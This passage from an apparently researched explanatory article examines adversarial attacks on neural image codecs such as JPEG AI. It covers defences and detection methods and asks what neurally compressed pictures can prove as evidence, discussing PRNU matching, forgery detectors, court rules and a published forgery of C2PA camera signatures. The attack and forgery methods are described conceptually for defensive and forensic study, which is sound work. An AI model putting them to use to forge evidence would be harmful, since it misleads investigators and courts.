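| Ballé2018 | 13.80 dB | 9.79 dB | 8.60 dB | 8.27 dB |
| Minnen | 12.68 dB | 8.90 dB | 10.86 dB | 8.62 dB |
| Cheng2020 | 16.13 dB | 10.60 dB | 10.82 dB | 9.14 dB |

Even with both defences, Ballé2018 multiplied the squared error of the perturbation by

10^(8.27/10) ≈ 6.7

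Without any defence, the codec magnified the attack by a factor of 24, measured in squared error, so an input change of about 2.5 brightness steps per pixel became an output error of about 12.5 steps. The defences roughly halved that error, to about 6.6 steps, but the codec still magnified the attack nearly sevenfold in squared error.

Chen and Ma also tried shrinking the picture before compression and enlarging it afterwards, and storing its pixel values with fewer bits. Both methods removed some of the perturbation but also removed real detail, even from clean pictures. Reducing each colour value from eight bits to four, for example, leaves only 16 levels. Even if the encoder picks the nearest level, the typical rounding error is about five brightness steps, twice the size of the perturbation. The combined loss from the processing and the remaining attack damage was about as large as the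 damage with no defence, or larger.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with the defence in mind. For instance, if the encoder flips every picture before compressing it, the attacker includes the flip when searching for an effective perturbation. Testing a defence with attacks prepared on the undefended codec shows only whether it works against an attacker who did not anticipate it.

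The self-ensemble is harder to defeat than a single flip, because a perturbation has to do serious damage in all eight orientations. An attacker could search for such a perturbation by repeatedly targeting whichever orientation is least damaged at that point. Chen and Ma do not describe testing this attack.

Bychkov and colleagues tested nine defences against adaptive attacks in NIC-RobustBench. Six flip, shift, rotate or recolour the picture, or combine such changes, then reverse the change after decoding. The other three use a neural network to clean the picture before compression. Two of these, DISCO and DiffPure, were among the strongest defences. DISCO did better on average, while DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, gave more consistent results. A simple flip also worked well.

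The flip's success as a defence is puzzling. The benchmark always uses the same flip, so an adaptive attacker can flip the photograph, attack it as usual and flip the result back. The defence then flips it again, and the encoder receives exactly the picture that the attacker prepared. The defence should achieve nothing unless the codec handles upside-down pictures unusually well. Bychkov and colleagues explain its success by saying that perturbations don't transfer to the flipped picture, but that would be true only if the attacker had ignored the flip. Kovalev and colleagues had earlier found flips and random shifts somewhat effective for JPEG AI, and the same doubt applies to their result for flips.

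The cleaning networks also added errors of their own, so in many cases an undefended codec gave better quality for its file size than a defended one, even on attacked pictures. They were also slow. On a data-centre processor, DiffPure took about 307 milliseconds for a Kodak photograph and DISCO took 173, while a flip took less than one. A camera that saves ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds for each. A diffusion model can also replace real detail with plausible detail before the codec starts, which makes cleaning a strange way to protect evidence.

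The benchmark's developers did not test adversarial training because they could find no publicly available codecs trained that way. They also did not test combinations of defences. No one has published an adaptive attack on the limited-precision defence against bitstream collisions.

### An encoder that corrects its own errors

The newest defence relies on an advantage that codecs have over classifiers. An encoder's job is to reproduce the picture it received, so it can decode its own file, compare the result with that picture and try again if the result is wrong. Software that labels an attacked photograph of a dog can't check its answer this way, because it isn't given the correct label.

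Wu and colleagues had tried such a correction in their study of attacks, but it needed many steps for each picture. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026) reduced it to one step. All three researchers also worked on *Control Your View*, the attack that replaces whole photographs. In the one-step method, the encoder adds random noise of up to about ten brightness levels to the input, then compresses and decodes the result. It calculates a loss from the file size and from the squared error and structural similarity between the decoded picture and the one it received. It then changes every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping the total change within ten levels, and compresses the result. If this correction doesn't improve the loss, the encoder uses the original picture.

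One step is often enough to restore an attacked picture because attacked pictures seem to occupy a narrow, winding region. The attacker needs hundreds of small steps to follow this region, but almost any large step in the right direction leaves it. Liang and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, based on how quickly the pictures recovered.

The defence was tested against two adaptive attacks. The first, BPDA, runs the defence normally but calculates the gradient as if the defence left the picture unchanged. The second calculates the gradient through the correction itself, which takes far more computation. With changes of up to 16 brightness steps per pixel, undefended codecs returned pictures with an average PSNR of 9.9 dB. With the defence, the average was 24.6 dB under the first attack and 25.0 dB under the second. If these scores compare the output with the clean picture,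 much of the remaining error may come from the perturbation itself, since changing every pixel by 16 steps gives a PSNR of 24 dB even without compression.

The defence worked less well against attacks on file size. It reduced the average from 18.0 to about 11.8 bits per pixel, which is still very high. It worked much better for one codec, DCAE, where it reduced the figure from 14.3 to between 1.1 and 1.3 bits per pixel.

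In some attacks, the attacker chooses what the decoded picture shows. These attacks can take tens of thousands of steps, so Liang and colleagues tested them only with an attacker who did not take the defence into account. The table shows the PSNR after each treatment.

| Codec | No defence | Random noise only | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCAE | 13.0 dB | 19.1 dB | 21.7 dB |
| CCA | 15.7 dB | 21.5 dB | 24.4 dB |
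| HiFi-VRIC | 12.6 dB | 16.5 dB | 24.0 dB |

Random noise alone undid a good part of the attack on all three codecs, which suggests that whole-picture replacements are fragile, at least when the attacker hasn't planned for noise. An attacker could make the perturbation more tolerant of noise by averaging over many noise patterns, but the search would take even longer.

Liang and colleagues argue that their defence shrinks the set of dangerous pictures, whereas adversarial training may only move it, since an attacker can run a new search against the retrained weights. Their reasoning about the defence is sound, because an encoder that keeps only improvements can never make the loss worse for a given picture. But dangerous pictures can still remain, and the file-size results show that many do. Their objection to adversarial training comes from research on classifiers, and they did not test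 a retrained codec.

Small forgeries could also escape the correction. If a changed digit makes 100 pixels in a Kodak photograph wrong by half the brightness range, the mean squared error rises by only 0.000064. Liang and colleagues multiply this error by 1,000, so the loss rises by about 0.06. A saving of 0.06 bits per pixel elsewhere would cancel the increase. The single step might still repair the digit, because it changes all pixels by the same amount regardless of their share of the loss, but the researchers did not test local forgeries.

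The defence changes only the encoder, so existing decoders can open the files. That would suit JPEG AI, whose standard doesn't specify the encoder, although the tests did not include JPEG AI. A camera using the defence would have to run the decoder and calculate gradients, which ordinary encoding doesn't require.

### Are realistic codecs harder to attack?

Some researchers try to protect image classifiers by compressing and decoding each picture before classification, in the hope that the codec will discard the perturbation. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) argues that neural codecs suit this purpose because they remove small perturbations while keeping pictures natural. Later that year, Räber, Aczel and colleagues tested the idea with stronger attacks in *Keep It Real*. They concluded that the benefit came from realistic reconstructions, not from compression itself.

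Their best evidence comes from CRDR, a codec with a setting for how much plausible but invented texture the decoder adds. The table shows how often a standard classifier identified the object correctly when the attacker knew the whole system and could change each pixel by up to four brightness steps.

| CRDR setting | No attack | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
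| High realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

The classifier was more accurate at high realism even on clean pictures, which explains part of the gap. But it also resisted the attack better at high realism, keeping 31% of its original accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 17% at low realism.

A defence can also look strong only because it gives the attacker useless gradients, a problem called gradient masking. For example, when the hyperprior codec was the defence, an ordinary white-box attack left the classifier's accuracy at about 79%, and replacing the codec's gradients with random numbers made little difference. When Räber and colleagues instead took gradients from a substitute network trained to imitate the codec, accuracy fell to 1%.

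CRDR did not collapse in this way. Attacks using its true gradients were usually the most effective or close to it, and higher realism did not make those gradients more erratic. This suggests that the added resistance is partly real. It is also modest. With changes of up to eight brightness levels, 400 attack steps reduced accuracy at high realism to 6.5%. When the researchers put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that already had strong defences, all 11 became less accurate.

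None of this makes a realistic codec safer for evidence. The classifier only has to recognise a car, which it can do even if the decoder has invented the number plate. Räber and colleagues note that the invented details may change under attack while the picture still looks real. That may explain why generative codecs did badly in Bychkov and colleagues' benchmark, which scored how closely the decoded picture matched its input. A realistic picture also lacks the blur or smearing that might have warned an investigator.

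### Unusual latents and file sizes

Attacked pictures often push some latent channels outside Chen and Ma's "safe zone", and checking for this could flag an attack. The compressed file contains the rounded latent, so an investigator could run the check years later without the original picture.

Chen and Ma show these outliers in example pictures but did not build a detector or count false alarms. A rough calculation suggests that the simplest version would produce too many. If a new picture comes from the same source as the 10,000 training pictures that define the safe zone, the chance that it sets a new maximum in a given channel is 1 in 10,001, and the same goes for the minimum. In a codec with 192 channels, the chance of at least one new record could be as high as

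2 × 192 / 10,001 ≈ 3.8%

A camera that saves 1,000 stills a day could then raise up to 38 false alarms daily, and probably more at night or in fog if the training pictures were mostly clear daylight scenes. Allowing a margin beyond the recorded range would reduce false alarms but also let weaker attacks through.

An attacker could respond by penalizing latent values outside the normal range during the search. This might weaken the attack, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Räber and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting attacks on classifiers, which is a reason for caution. Adversarial training also makes the latents of attacked pictures look more normal, so retraining a codec this way may make the alarm less sensitive.

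Checking file size is even easier, but attacks on picture quality usually enlarge files only modestly. That growth would be hard to notice because ordinary photographs differ in file size by far more. A fixed camera makes the comparison easier because the scene stays the same, though rain, crowds and night-time noise also enlarge files. The check should work much better against attacks that make files many times larger, including most of the published whole-photograph replacements.

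An attacker could limit the growth in file size by including it in the search and accepting a less damaging or less accurate result. An encoder that aims for a fixed file size would also hide the growth by choosing a coarser setting. No published study appears to give a false-alarm rate for detecting attacks by file size.

### Checking the reconstruction before discarding the original

The most direct check is for the encoder to decode its own file and compare the result with the picture it received. If they differ too much, it can use a higher quality setting or save a conventional JPEG. This comparison would easily catch the whole-photograph attacks, which reduced the reconstructions from undefended codecs to 13 to 16 dB in the tests above.

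An encoder that checks only a single score for the whole picture would miss a small forgery. If the 100 wrong pixels in the digit example all lie within one 16-by-16-pixel window, that window's PSNR is only 10 dB, compared with 42 dB for the whole photograph. The encoder should therefore check small windows and react to the worst one.

Such a check would also react to errors that no attacker caused. Bychkov and colleagues note that some of JPEG AI's failures on ordinary photographs resemble the results of attacks. Hofer and Böhme's counts suggest that the check would often react to such errors at low bitrates. When a picture is used as evidence, an alarm about a wrong digit is useful whether an attacker or the codec caused the error. Alarms about harmless differences in grass or foliage would be a greater nuisance, especially with generative decoders.

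Kovalev and colleagues tried two measures that could refine the check: one detects shifts in colour, and the other compares local texture with that of an ordinary JPEG. In about 3,000 pictures with visible errors, the colour measure correlated at 0.72 with the drop in PSNR caused by attacks, while the texture measure showed little correlation. The researchers had already removed pictures in which the measures detected nothing, so the test does not show how often the measures would give false alarms.

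An attacker who knows the threshold could keep the difference in every window just below it. Staying under that limit would rule out crude damage but perhaps not a faint change to a blurred digit. Someone who controls the encoder could switch the check off. The check also would not catch a picture that was altered before it reached the encoder, as with the cloak that made people vanish.

JPEG AI may leave another gap, because the same file can legitimately be decoded with any of three synthesis transforms. An attacker might look for a picture that decodes correctly with the transform the encoder checks but wrongly with the one on the viewer's computer. Nobody appears to have tested whether such pictures exist. To close the gap, the encoder would have to check all three transforms.

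## What can a neurally compressed picture prove as evidence?

A neurally compressed picture can be good evidence that a car was in front of a camera but much weaker evidence of the last digit on its number plate. Miscompressions mostly affect small details, which investigators often need. A court may also want to know whether anyone altered the file and which camera recorded it, and each of these points needs separate evidence.

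Suppose that a camera outside a shop saves a ten-second clip as a sequence of JPEG AI pictures. The clip shows a car leaving after a burglary, with a plate that seems to end in 64. The recorder keeps the compressed file and discards the uncompressed pictures. Two days later a police officer copies the file. An analyst decodes it and enlarges the plate, and at the trial a prosecutor shows the enlargement to the jury. The jurors then have three separate things to decide:

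- whether the file is unchanged
- whether this camera recorded it
- whether the decoded picture matches the scene that was in front of the lens

### What a hash can show

The officer calculates a SHA-256 hash while copying the file. If the file still has the same hash at the trial, nobody has changed it since the officer made the copy. The hash can't show whether somebody replaced the file on the recorder in the two days before that. A camera that hashes and signs each file when saving it would make such a replacement detectable.

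A hash can't show which camera recorded the clip, because anyone can calculate a hash for any file. It also can't show that the plate is right. If the encoder turned a 68 into a 64, the file contains the wrong number and the hash will still match. With at least some older codecs, two visibly different pictures can even compress to the same file.

The jury sees only a picture that a decoder made from the file. JPEG AI permits three synthesis transforms, and the same file can give slightly different pixels on different devices. The analyst should therefore record which decoder and settings produced the enlargement, and also hash the decoded picture. Otherwise the defence may decode the same untouched file, get a slightly different image of the plate and wrongly suspect tampering.

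### Which camera recorded it?

Examiners usually link a picture to a camera through its sensor noise. Small manufacturing flaws make some pixels on a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others. The resulting pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), is present in every picture the sensor takes. To find it, an examiner cleans the picture *I* with a noise filter *F* and keeps what the filter removed:

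*N* = *I* − *F*(*I*)

Averaging *N* over many pictures from one camera gives the camera's fingerprint, because the scenes and random noise cancel out while the fixed pattern remains. The examiner then measures how strongly the disputed picture's *N* correlates with the fingerprint, usually with a score called the peak-to-correlation energy. A value above 60 generally counts as a match.

The method has a good record with conventional pictures. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) traces its standardisation for court use to a study of 1,053,580 JPEG images from about 6,900 cameras. But the threshold of 60 can fail badly on pictures that software has shaped. In *Boon or Bane* (2026), Klier and Baier compared AI-generated pictures with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. All 51 test pictures from ChatGPT 5 "matched" all 22 phones, and the false-match rate for Adobe's Firefly Image 4 was 61%.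 An examiner who compared a fake picture only with the suspect's phone would have reported a match. Comparing it with a few unrelated phones would have exposed the problem, because it matched those too. Cropping every picture to its central 512 by 512 pixels removed the false matches without harming the correct ones.

None of these figures comes from pictures saved with a neural codec, and two findings suggest that PRNU matching may be less reliable on such pictures. PRNU looks like faint noise, and Chen and Ma found that neural codecs tend to weaken noise. In a related experiment, *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) replaced a camera's normal processing with a neural network and reported that the rate of correct matches dropped by 20%, compared with 14% for mismatched standard processing.

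The decoder may also add a pattern of its own. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, show a regular grid in the frequency spectrum of JPEG AI pictures, which they attribute to the way the decoder enlarges the latent. Pictures from different cameras could share this grid if they go through the same decoder. Klier and Baier describe a similar problem with smartphones, where patterns from the manufacturer's software probably caused false matches between phones of the same brand.

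In the burglary case, the examiner could record reference pictures with the shop's own camera at the same codec settings. *PRNU-Bench* (2025) reports that more than 50 reference pictures are usually required and warns that resizing disturbs the pattern. The examiner should also test other cameras that use the same codec, to measure how often the codec produces false matches. Nobody appears to have published that rate for JPEG AI.

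### When the uncompressed picture is gone

If the recorder had kept the uncompressed picture, the analyst could compare the plate in both versions in seconds. The encoder could have made the same comparison while the original still existed. Without the original, only the compressed file is left, and many different originals could have produced it. Hofer writes that examiners often cannot reliably spot a change of meaning from the decoded picture alone, because the affected area looks plausible and fits its surroundings.

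Small background details can decide a case. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, a bystander's phone photograph helped the police identify one of the suspects in a crowd. Hofer and Böhme point out that the relevant part made up 0.2% of the pixels. In a 12-megapixel photograph, that would be a square about 155 pixels wide. The miscompressions in the SCLIC dataset averaged 41 to 54 pixels a side at the low setting, so a single one could cover a face in that square.

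People who take photographs like this don't know which details will matter later, and the encoder has no way to identify them either. A codec that allocates bits to whatever contributes most to the overall score may give very few to a stranger in the background. Pictures of one large object against a plain background are less prone to miscompression, so the presence of the car is safer evidence than its plate.

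An analyst who can't recover the original can at least measure how often the system gets such details wrong. For example, the analyst could mount known plates on a car, film them with the same camera at the same distance, light and codec settings, and count the misread digits. If 300 digits all come out right, the true error rate is probably below

3 / 300 = 1%

at 95% confidence. The estimate holds only for similar conditions, so a test in daylight says little about a picture taken at night. But it would give the court an error rate for this camera, which no published study can provide. The SCLIC counts show how many photographs contain at least one miscompression and not how often a given digit changes.

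Using several frames from the clip may also help. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of showing a digit wrongly, at least three out of five frames would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. A codec that tends to reconstruct a blurred 8 as a 4 could make the same mistake in every frame, so five matching frames could still be wrong. The frames are most useful when the car changes size and position between them, because the encoder then compresses the digit again in different surroundings.

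### Traces of JPEG AI

Hofer divides forensic clues into those in the content of the scene, those in the file's metadata, and those in the statistics of the pixel values. A neural codec can interfere with the clues in the scene and in the pixel statistics. Examiners sometimes look for pasted objects by checking whether all the shadows point away from the same light source. Hofer and Böhme warn that a neural codec may change the direction of a shadow, so a genuine picture could fail this test.

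Examiners have spent about twenty years building tools that analyze pixel statistics using the quirks of JPEG, and these tools do not carry over to JPEG AI. Bergmann and colleagues proposed three replacements. They chose simple calculations with a small classifier because an expert witness has to be able to explain the result in court.

The first test by Bergmann and colleagues detects whether JPEG AI has compressed a picture. An examiner who has the JPEG AI file already knows this, but often someone has decoded the picture and saved it in another format. JPEG AI separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at half the width and height. When the decoder converts the picture back to red, green and blue, the fine detail in the three colours is more alike than it was before. Ordinary JPEG treats colour similarly and leaves a weaker version of the same trace. On 200 photographs and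 their compressed copies, the best version of the test was right 85.6% of the time at 0.06 bits per pixel, 78.5% at 0.5 and 71.0% at 2.0, compared with 50% for guessing. Bergmann and colleagues say that practical use would need an accuracy above 90%.

A forger who edits a decoded picture has to compress it again to get a JPEG AI file, so the second test checks for recompression. Each round of compression changes the picture less than the round before. The examiner compresses the disputed picture three more times and measures how much it changes. The table shows how well this test separated pictures compressed once at 0.75 bits per pixel from pictures compressed twice, the second time at 0.75.

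| Bits per pixel in the first round | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 92.0% |
| 0.25 | 87.9% |
| 0.50 | 72.5% |
| 0.75 | 54.8% |
| 1.00 | 51.8% |
| 2.00 | 51.1% |

The test for recompression works when the first compression was harsher than the second. A forger would more likely save the edited picture at its original setting, and in that case the test is hardly better than chance. A positive result also wouldn't prove forgery, since a police officer may recompress a picture by exporting it in a convenient format.

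The third test is meant to separate genuine JPEG AI pictures from AI-generated ones. Both come from neural decoders and can show similar grids in their frequency spectra, but only a codec rounds its latent. The examiner runs the disputed picture through a codec's encoder and checks how closely each of 320 latent channels matches its own rounded version. Bergmann and colleagues trained the test's classifier on JPEG AI pictures at 0.25 bits per pixel and on pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL.

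| Pictures tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JPEG AI, 0.06 bits per pixel | 98.5% |
| JPEG AI, 0.25 bits per pixel | 97.7% |
| JPEG AI, 0.75 bits per pixel | 91.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97.7% |
| DALL-E 2 | 95.0% |
| Midjourney 5 | 94.5% |
| Firefly | 83.9% |
| Glide | 53.8% |

These are good results for such a simple test, although it did little better than chance on Glide, a generator it had not seen in training. The generators are also old by late 2026. A more basic limit is that the test only detects rounding. If a forger generates a picture and saves it as JPEG AI, the codec rounds its latent too, so the fake should acquire much the same trace as a genuine photograph.

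### When forgery detectors go wrong

A detector can fail by clearing a fake or by accusing a genuine picture, and neural compression can cause both.

*AI-Based Compression* (Berthet and Dugelay, 2022) tested CAT-Net, a forgery detector that finds pasted areas by checking where the traces of JPEG compression don't match the rest of the picture. Forged pictures were recompressed with HiFiC's high-quality model and, for comparison, with JPEG at nearly the same PSNR. CAT-Net's average precision, which is 1 when the detector marks exactly the right areas, fell from 0.94 to 0.45 after JPEG and to 0.20 after HiFiC. With random noise added at the same PSNR, as a forger might do on purpose, it was 0.30.

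On genuine pictures, CAT-Net became slightly more accurate after HiFiC compression, classifying 92.3% of pixels correctly instead of 88.5%. The codec had erased the traces CAT-Net relies on, so it flagged less in any picture. The test used only 50 images, but the mechanism is easy to understand. In the burglary case, a clean result from such a detector would mean very little, since the pictures were never JPEGs.

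Detectors of AI-generated pictures tend to make the opposite error. Bergmann and colleagues report that earlier research found such detectors labelling genuine photographs as fake after JPEG AI compression, and that retraining the detectors on JPEG AI pictures did not greatly reduce the false alarms. A defence lawyer could run the burglary clip through one of these detectors and have it flagged as fake, although nobody had altered it.

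Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 disputed pictures is AI-generated and that a detector is right 97.7% of the time on both kinds, as in the best matched case in the table above. Of the pictures it labels as generated, the share that really are is

(0.01 × 0.977) / (0.01 × 0.977 + 0.99 × 0.023) ≈ 30%

The other 70% would be genuine, so an alarm is a reason to examine a picture more closely but a poor reason to throw it out.

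Forgers can also attack the detectors directly. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes small perturbations that make generated pictures pass as real. Light JPEG compression disrupted the perturbations and helped the detectors a little. Stronger compression cancelled the benefit because it also made the detectors worse at telling generated pictures from real ones even without an attack, and the altered fakes generally still passed.

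Conventional codecs can also mislead examiners. Hofer found that mozjpeg, a JPEG encoder from Mozilla, adjusts coefficients to save space, which can interfere with a forensic method. An examiner who assumes standard JPEG behaviour may mistake the result for tampering. Hofer also built detectors for mozjpeg's traces, so examiners can check for this harmless explanation first. They will need a similar check for JPEG AI, and the tests by Bergmann and colleagues are a start.

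### Recognition software after compression

Police may also run face-recognition software on the clip or on a photograph in a database. If someone has perturbed the picture to fool the software, later compression may remove some of the perturbation.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, a study from the face-recognition company Innovatrics, measured how well three such attacks survive different codecs. The attackers had no access to the recognition software. In one of the two strongest attacks, they replaced a face's fine detail with crafted high-frequency noise, changing each pixel by up to about 15 brightness steps. Before compression, this attack lowered the similarity score between a face and its attacked copy by 0.37, from 1 (identical pictures) to 0.63. The table shows how much the attack still lowered the score after the researchers compressed both clean and attacked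 faces to a fixed file size.

| Codec | Loss at 1,024 bytes | Loss at 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| JPEG | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| WebP | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Innovatrics' larger neural codec | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| JPEG AI | 0.35 | 0.32 |

JPEG AI and Innovatrics' own codec let most of the attack through. The JPEG AI figures are less certain because they come from 300 face crops and two recognition models, while the other figures come from more than 11,000 crops and four models. The study measured similarity scores, not how often the attack changed a match into a non-match.

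The codecs that removed the attack best also did the most damage to clean faces. At 512 bytes, JPEG 2000 had an equal error rate of 19.5%, meaning that when the threshold was set to make both error rates equal, the software missed 19.5% of true matches and accepted 19.5% of false ones. Innovatrics' codec had a rate of 0.22%. A codec that preserves the fine detail the software needs will also preserve much of a perturbation made of fine detail. This is partly why JPEG AI, which is good at keeping faces recognisable, did poorly against the attack.

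The order of attack and compression also matters. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, tested this with JPEG on software that names the object in a picture. On one collection of small pictures, the software was right 79.3% of the time without an attack. Accuracy fell to 45.9% when the researchers attacked the pictures and then compressed them, and to 8.5% when they compressed first. They explain that compression pushes a picture closer to the point where the software changes its answer, so a small perturbation is then enough to change it.

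The size of this effect is uncertain because Evans and colleagues give two figures for the same attack without compression, 23.4% in the text and 10.0% in a table. Later compression clearly undid part of the attack, but if 10.0% is right, earlier compression hardly helped the attacker. They did not test a neural codec. For the burglary clip, an analyst should run recognition software on pictures decoded directly from the original file. Someone who tampers with an already decoded copy has the advantage that no later compression will weaken the change.

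### Signing pictures at capture

A camera can protect a file from the start by signing it. The best-known system is C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA camera attaches a signed record of the picture's origin, and editing programs can add their changes to the record. A valid signature should show that the file is unchanged since the last signed step and that a particular kind of camera produced it.

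In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that attackers can forge this record on Android phones. The attack targeted Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating that the C2PA programme currently defines. The app's signing key sits in a protected chip. An attacker who gains full control of the phone's operating system can make the chip sign any file, including an AI-generated picture, without extracting the key. Google's servers check that the phone's start-up software is locked and up to date before they issue a key, but a phone hacked through a software flaw still passes.

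Buchanan first used a hardware attack. After trying it on two models, Buchanan later recommended a public program that uses a software flaw to take over fully updated Pixel phones. The C2PA verification site accepted a signed AI-generated picture as an unedited photograph, and YouTube labelled a signed fake video as "captured with a camera" until Google apparently removed the label. Google can patch the software flaw, but Buchanan argues that the hardware weakness can't realistically be patched in existing phones.

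A valid signature from an affected phone therefore shows that nobody has changed the file since the phone signed it, but no longer that the phone's sensor took the picture. The demonstration covers Android phones, so it is weak evidence about dedicated surveillance cameras, but any camera whose software can make a chip sign arbitrary files could have the same problem. Buchanan also mentions the cruder trick of photographing a screen that shows a fake. The signature would then be genuine, and the decoded picture would faithfully match what was in front of the lens.

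Even a perfect signature wouldn't protect the burglary clip from a compression error in the plate number. If the camera signs the compressed file, it signs a file that already contains the wrong digit. A signature on the uncompressed picture can't be checked once the recorder has discarded that picture.

*ZK-JPEG* (Dittmer, Near and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around that second difficulty for ordinary JPEG. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. Here, the proof shows that a given JPEG is the correct compression of a particular original, which the photographer committed to in advance but keeps secret. Together with a camera's signature on the original, the proof links the published JPEG to what the camera recorded. The method also allows approved edits, such as blurring a bystander's face.

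Proving that a picture was compressed correctly is useful for JPEG, because JPEG limits how far the decoded picture can stray from the original. A neural codec has no such limit. Its encoder could turn an 8 into a 4 while following its weights exactly, and the proof would still hold. A more useful proof would show that no small window of the decoded picture differs from the signed original by more than a fixed amount.

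Such a proof would also have to cover the decoder, which would take a lot of computation. A plain implementation of JPEG's DCT takes about 16 multiplications per pixel, while JPEG AI's three synthesis transforms take between 14,000 and 215,000, or roughly 900 to 13,000 times as many. The proof would also apply only to the transform it covered. Nobody appears to have built such a proof for a neural codec.

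A codec can also build protection into the picture itself. In 2024, Chen-Hsiu Huang and Ja-Ling Wu proposed the Secure Learned Image Codec (SLIC), which hides a watermark in the latent. The watermark behaves like an adversarial perturbation. The decoded picture looks normal, but editing and recompressing it causes visible damage. Because the method uses the instability of neural codecs to reveal edits, a forger who saves the edited picture without compressing it through a neural codec may never trigger the damage.

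The table shows what each method can contribute when it works as intended.

| Method | Is the file unchanged? | Did this camera record it? | Does the decoded picture match the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, from the moment someone records the hash | No | No |
| Sensor noise | Only by revealing some edits | Often, but untested on JPEG AI | No |
| C2PA signature | Yes, from the moment of signing | Yes, unless an attacker can misuse the key | No |
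| ZK-JPEG with a signed original | Yes, apart from the edits it permits | Yes, if the camera's signature is sound | For JPEG, within its normal loss; not for neural codecs |
| SLIC | May reveal edits after recompression | No | No |

### What courts have decided so far

No published court decision appears to involve a neural codec or an attack on one. The closest case is *Washington v. Puloka*, a murder case in King County, Washington. The defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. In March 2024 the judge excluded the sharpened version, partly because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the method and partly because nobody could properly review how the software added detail.

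The same objections could apply to a generative decoder, which also supplies detail that the camera's file does not contain. But in *Puloka* the original video still existed, so the jury could do without the sharpened one. With the burglary clip, the decoded picture is the only version available, and excluding it would mean losing the recording altogether. A judge might instead admit the clip as evidence that a car left the scene and restrict what witnesses may say about the plate. The *Puloka* ruling came from one state trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

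The US Federal Rules of Evidence deal fairly well with copying and less well with lossy decoding. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify a digital copy, typically by comparing hashes. Rule 1001 treats a printout or screen display as an "original" if it accurately reflects the stored information. A decoded JPEG AI picture can meet that definition even if the file misrepresents the plate, because the picture accurately reflects the file. Rule 901 also allows a party to show that a process "produces an accurate result", and the natural way to do so would be to test it on known plates.

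A proposed Rule 707 would go further by requiring judges to apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. The federal judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments, but it is unclear whether a judge would count a camera with a neural codec as one. If the rule did apply, the prosecutor would need to show that the codec works reliably for the detail in dispute.

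Courts have already faced both of the wider risks with deepfakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge threw out a lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as evidence. In a 2023 case over a fatal Tesla crash, by contrast, the company's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge refused to let a famous person avoid questions about recordings just because fakes of them exist.

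Neural codecs give both sides in a dispute over a license plate better arguments. A matching hash, a valid signature and a sharp picture can all be cited in support of a number that the codec got wrong, and a correct number can be challenged with published miscompressions and a detector that classifies the clip as synthetic. Viewers who compare pictures also tend to mistake codec errors for deliberate edits, so an honest police officer could be accused of tampering because of an encoder error. Neither a sharp picture nor a general claim that codecs can change digits should be enough to settle whether the number is correct. Both sides would do better to argue about the bitrate, the size of the digits and the results of tests on the same camera.

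Existing forensic guidance helps with part of this. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a US body of forensic practitioners, advises examiners to collect video in its native format and avoid conversions that compress it again. The Innovatrics study shows how much damage conversion can do, even between conventional codecs. One recognition model had an equal error rate of about 0.8% on faces compressed to 1,024 bytes with either JPEG XL or HEIF. The rate rose to 17.1% when faces were compressed with JPEG XL and then converted to HEIF at the same size. Surveillance stills are normally much larger than a kilobyte, so the damage should be smaller, but an officer who exports a clip to a more convenient format could still lose details that the native file preserved.
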